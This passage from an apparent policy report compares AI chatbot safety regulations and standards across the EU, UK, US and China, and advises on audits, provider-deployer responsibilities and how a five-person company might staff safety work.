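| Named person | UK illegal content codes, measures ICU A2 and ICS A2: someone accountable to the most senior governing body | Platforms and search services of any size | Yes, but a company may meet the Act's duties another way |
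| Named person | DSA, Article 41(2): a head of compliance who reports to the management body | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes for X and Google Search; ChatGPT by January 2027 |
| Independence | DSA, Article 41(1): a compliance function independent of operations | As above | As above |
| Independence | China, 4.3.1(c): different people label data and review the labels | Generative AI services offered to the public | Yes, as a recommended standard |
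| Review interval | DSA, Articles 34(1) and 37(1): yearly risk assessment and independent audit | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes for X and Google Search; ChatGPT by January 2027 |
| Review interval | China, B.1.1 to B.1.3: keyword list weekly, test questions monthly | Generative AI services offered to the public | Yes, as reference methods |
| Review interval | California SB 1119: yearly child-safety risk assessment, plus an independent audit | Operators of companion chatbots | No |
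| Review before a change | UK Online Safety Act, sections 9(4) and 26(4): new risk assessment before a significant change | Platforms and search services | Yes |
| Deadline | EU code of practice, Measure 9.3: first report 2 to 15 days after learning of a serious incident | Signatories with the most capable models | Yes, voluntary |
| Deadline | US Take It Down Act, section 3: removal within 48 hours of a valid request | Platforms for users' content | Yes |
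| Deadline | California SB 243, section 22603: yearly report on crisis referrals | Operators of companion chatbots | From 1 July 2027 |
| Test | EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(a): adversarial testing | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Yes |
| Test | China, 5.2(a): at least 90% of sampled replies free of listed risks | Generative AI services offered to the public | Yes, as a recommended standard |
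| Procedure | California SB 243, section 22602(b): a published protocol on suicide and self-harm | Operators of companion chatbots | Yes |

### Named people and independent functions

Article 41 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, has the most detailed requirements for how a company organises itself. The compliance function must have enough authority and resources to do its work, and direct access to the management body. Its head must be an independent senior manager, whom the company can't remove without the management body's approval. The management body must review at least once a year how the company handles its risks.

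These are real protections, but the head of compliance can only warn the management body, not stop a launch. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers were in a similar position when they objected to adult mode. The protection against removal also covers only the head of compliance, not a policy writer or red-teamer who displeases an executive.

In the United States, the strongest demand for independence came in a letter from state and territorial Attorneys General (2025) to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The coalition had 42 members, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). The Attorneys General were worried about sycophantic replies and what chatbots were telling children, and wanted the companies to commit to 16 changes by 16 January 2026. The sixth was "Separate revenue optimization from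 decisions about model safety." The seventh was to name the executives responsible for these problems and tie safety results to the performance measures of staff and leaders.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* notes that such letters have no legal force, but the signatories warned that companies might already be breaking state laws. They also didn't define "separate". It could mean that nobody responsible for revenue may approve a release, or that such a person may approve it as long as someone whose pay doesn't depend on revenue can block it. The second reading is more practical, because somebody has to weigh a product's benefits against its risks, and it matches the release rule proposed earlier.

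Georgetown Law (2025) had already published the identical sentence about revenue in a list of proposals on 3 November. The list also proposed publishing the approval process for releases and documenting who authorised each one. The attorneys general left this out, which is a pity, because an outsider can check who signed off on a release much more easily than whether a separation is in place.

Their demand about performance measures could backfire because they also wanted companies to log incidents publicly, and a manager whose bonus falls with each logged incident has a reason to log fewer. It would be safer to judge managers on whether repairs and retests happen on time.

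### Deadlines and review intervals

Under the EU code of practice, a company has two days to make its first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The ten days start when the company learns that its model was involved. Lawyers usually send the report, but the first person to know may be a support worker reading email. If she doesn't recognise the email as a possible incident, the lawyers may not find out until most of the ten days have gone. Support staff therefore need a short list of events that they must pass on the same day, such as any claim that a user has died or been seriously hurt.

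The attorneys general suggested a much shorter limit of 24 hours for responding to high-risk replies. Responding is easier than reporting, because switching off a feature takes minutes while finding the cause can take days.

California's yearly report under SB 243 is slower and narrower. Operators must report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. The referral count, like a count of bans, can rise without any change in users' behaviour. The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation but does not require operators to report how many people they missed.

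Fixed review intervals can also miss changes made between reviews. OpenAI updated GPT-4o so often that a yearly assessment could have left several versions unexamined. The DSA therefore requires another assessment before a company deploys a function that is likely to have a critical impact on its risks. Britain requires one before any significant change, and section 5.4 of the Chinese standard says companies should have a procedure for repeating their own assessment after important model updates. According to Brinsa (2026), in *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*, California's SB 1119 also requires operators to assess risks before new releases. How well these rules work depends on how a company defines a significant change, and few companies would have counted the one-line edit to Grok's prompt as one.

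### China's test numbers

The Chinese standard gives more numbers than any of the others. Its appendix of reference methods describes a keyword list of at least 10,000 entries and a bank of at least 2,000 questions that might draw out harmful replies. The company also keeps at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. In testing, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. Including both groups is useful because a model that refused everything would fail.

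The questions cover 31 types of risk, many of which have more to do with political control than with users' safety. The first is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and heroes, so a company can't comply just by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

The 90% pass mark applies to all the risks together, which makes it a weak test for any single one. Each political or discriminatory risk needs at least 50 questions in the bank, while endangering someone's physical or mental health needs only 20. If testers draw 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000, they can expect about ten of those 20. The model could answer all ten harmfully and still score 99%. A company that cares about self-harm would have to set a separate pass mark for it, with many more questions.

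The standard also affects how companies divide the work. Every label on safety training data needs approval from a reviewer who didn't write it. Companies must also employ monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service. These employees' duties include following changes in national policy and analysing complaints, so they do some of the work of both policy and operations.

### Voluntary frameworks

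NIST, the US government's standards institute, publishes an AI Risk Management Framework that organises risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Companies that follow it document who is responsible for what and decide how often to review their risks. The framework is free and covers every kind of AI, but NIST doesn't certify that companies follow it.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and outside auditors can certify a company against it. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a check each year in between. The company has to assign responsibilities, run internal audits on a schedule it sets, and choose auditors for them who can be impartial. It also chooses which parts of the business the certificate covers. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

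The framework closest to content safety comes from the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, a group of technology companies. It lists 35 practices under five commitments, which cover product development, governance, enforcement, improvement and transparency. Assessors rate each practice's maturity on a five-step scale.

None of the three sets a minimum recall or a retraining schedule for classifiers. A company could hold an ISO certificate while its classifier missed half of all violations, as long as the company had documented the problem and a plan for dealing with it. The Partnership's list is probably the most useful for someone setting up the four functions. ISO certification makes more sense for a company whose business customers want independent proof.

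### What an auditor can verify

The EU's audit rules require auditors to reach a "reasonable" level of assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence that they haven't missed an error or omission. This level is easier to reach for some claims than for others.

An auditor can confirm that a head of compliance reports to the board, that somebody signed each accepted risk, and that reviewers recorded which version of the rule they applied. She can rerun stored tests and compare the results with the company's. She can also check a keyword list's edit history to confirm that it changed every week. It is harder to judge whether the changes were useful, because adding one word a week would meet a weekly update requirement.

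Samples can mislead an auditor too. If a company has closed 200 red-team findings and 20 of the faults have returned, an auditor who retests 20 findings at random has about an 11% chance of finding none of them. Missed violations are harder to check, because estimating their number takes thousands of labelled conversations. Most auditors will therefore review the company's method and recalculate its figures instead of producing their own.

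An auditor can judge whether a head of safety feels free to block a launch only from indirect evidence, for example how many launches she has blocked or delayed, how often the chief executive overruled her, and what former employees say. Three years without a block might mean that every release was safe, or that she had learned not to object.

Companies under the DSA must publish their audit reports, although they may remove confidential material. Audit reports under California's SB 1119 will stay confidential, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119*. Confidentiality may make staff more candid with the auditor, but parents won't be able to use the reports to compare chatbots. In September, California also passed laws on the auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office described them as the country's first standards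 for independent AI audits.

### When the product runs on another company's model

Many chatbots run on a model that another company supplies, and the rules differ on which company is responsible. California's SB 243 applies to the "operator" that makes the chatbot available to users, which is usually the deployer. The EU AI Act puts its model-testing duties on the model's provider. China's standard covers services offered through either a chat window or a programming interface, so it can apply to both the deployer and the model supplier.

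| Part of the work | What the provider can do | What is left to the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Model's behaviour | Train refusals and test them in general use | Test them with its own prompt, languages and customers |
| Filters | Block the gravest harms for all customers | Add filters for its own rules and audience |
| Users | See requests, and sometimes a code for each user | Know users' ages, accounts and complaints |
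| Attacks | Notice one trick appearing in many products | Notice one user returning under a new name |
| Bans and appeals | Cut off the deployer or, if it sends user codes, one user | Decide individual cases and hear appeals |

OpenAI lets deployers send a coded identifier for each user with their requests. Without one, OpenAI may see a stream of dangerous requests from a single business account and have to either tolerate them or cut off every customer of that business. Adding the identifiers takes an engineer an hour or two and is well worth doing.

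The provider's terms also limit red-teaming. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers from bypassing their safeguards, although Anthropic allows it with prior permission. A tester who spends a week trying to extract self-harm advice can look exactly like an attacker, so the deployer should get written permission first and run the tests from a separate account. Otherwise, it may lose access to the model.

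Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models enough documentation to understand what the models can and can't do. (The Act calls these companies "downstream providers" and uses "deployer" for an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work.) A tutoring company can't learn from general documentation how the model will respond to a 14-year-old typing in Welsh, and only the company can test that.

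Updates cause the most trouble because some model names always point to the provider's latest version, so the model can change without the deployer doing anything. Other names refer to a fixed version that stays the same until the provider retires it. A deployer should use a fixed version, because regression tests are of little use if the model could change soon after they are run.

Suppliers eventually retire fixed model versions. Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. If notice arrives on 1 March, the deployer could spend the first week running its tests on the new model and the next two adjusting the prompt and filters. It could then give the new model to a tenth of its users for two weeks, which would leave more than three weeks to fix any problems. A company that first looks at the new model on 25 April probably won't have time to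 fix the problems it finds.

The system prompt needs particular attention because a provider's best safety results may depend on one that the deployer doesn't use, as Claude Fable 5.1's results on suicide did.

Before signing, a deployer should ask the provider for notice of changes to its filters as well as its models, a contact who answers at night, and a promise to report serious faults it finds. Small customers have little power to change a standard contract, but they can ask two providers for these terms and choose the one with the better response.

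### Four functions in a company of five

A five-person company might sell a homework tutor for teenagers, built on another company's model. If users have 20,000 conversations a week and a classifier flags 60 of them, reading the flagged conversations at four minutes each takes four hours a week. The company might divide the rest of the safety work as follows.

| Person | Safety work | Hours a week |
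|---|---|---|
| Founder | Approves releases, signs accepted risks, hears appeals | 1 |
| Head of customer support | Reads flagged cases and complaints; writes the rules | 6 |
| First engineer | Maintains the prompt, filters and regression tests | 4 |
| Second engineer | Approves prompt edits and covers for the first engineer | 1 |
| Designer | Attacks the product, retests repairs and closes findings | 3 |

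The total is 15 hours, or 7.5% of the company's working week. Combining policy and operations works well here because the person who reads the cases soon learns where the rules are unclear. She might interpret a rule to suit her earlier decisions, so the founder hears appeals.

**The same person should not do both engineering and red-teaming.** As in a larger company, the engineer who made a repair shouldn't decide whether it works. The Chinese rule on labels is based on the same idea, that people are poor judges of their own work. In such a small company the engineers may be the most skilled attackers, and they should report any fault they find, but the designer should decide whether it is fixed.

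Five people can't cover nights as well as their other work, so the tutor has to show a helpline number automatically when a user mentions suicide. If the tutor counts as a companion chatbot, SB 243 also requires this referral, a published protocol, and reminders to take a break, sent at least every three hours to users known to be minors.

SB 243 has no exemption for small companies. Someone injured because an operator broke the law can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If the helpline notice failed and 30 users were injured, with one violation each, the company would owe them at least $30,000 plus legal fees.

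Adam's Law will also require operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The tutoring company should choose the second option, because nearly all its users are teenagers and it would avoid collecting identity documents. It could also limit the product to homework help and have it carry nothing over from one conversation to the next. That would leave much less for five people to police, and it might take the product outside the definition of a companion chatbot, though a lawyer should confirm this.

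### Do fixed duties encourage minimum compliance?

Supporters of fixed duties can cite 2026, when OpenAI and Google reorganised their safety teams within weeks and staff had little say. A company under Article 41 could still move its compliance staff around, but it couldn't abolish the function or leave it without a head. A legal duty also helps a manager who is competing with every product team for money. Her request for two more analysts is much stronger if the company could be fined for refusing it, and DSA fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover.

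The opposite worry is that companies will do only what the rules require. X filed its yearly risk reports under the DSA without listing Grok as a risk. An engineer at the Chinese online retailer in the red-teaming interviews said the company aimed only to avoid last place on compliance. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published the English translation of the Chinese standard, and the center's editors doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

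X's reports are the best evidence for this worry, but they also show why the duty is useful. Although the duty didn't prevent the failure, it made X answerable for its preparation as well as for the result, and it gave the European Commission grounds for part of its case against X. Without it, regulators would have had to wait for harmful images and then argue about each one.

Nobody has compared similar chatbot companies with and without such duties, so the size of either effect is unknown. The effect probably depends on what the rule requires. Requirements for a named person, a separate checker and a deadline for the next review are hard to satisfy with paperwork alone and don't become outdated when the technology changes. A pass mark is more likely to become a target. If a test requires 90% and a model scores 91%, its engineers can tell their manager that it complies, and the manager may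 then move them to other work.
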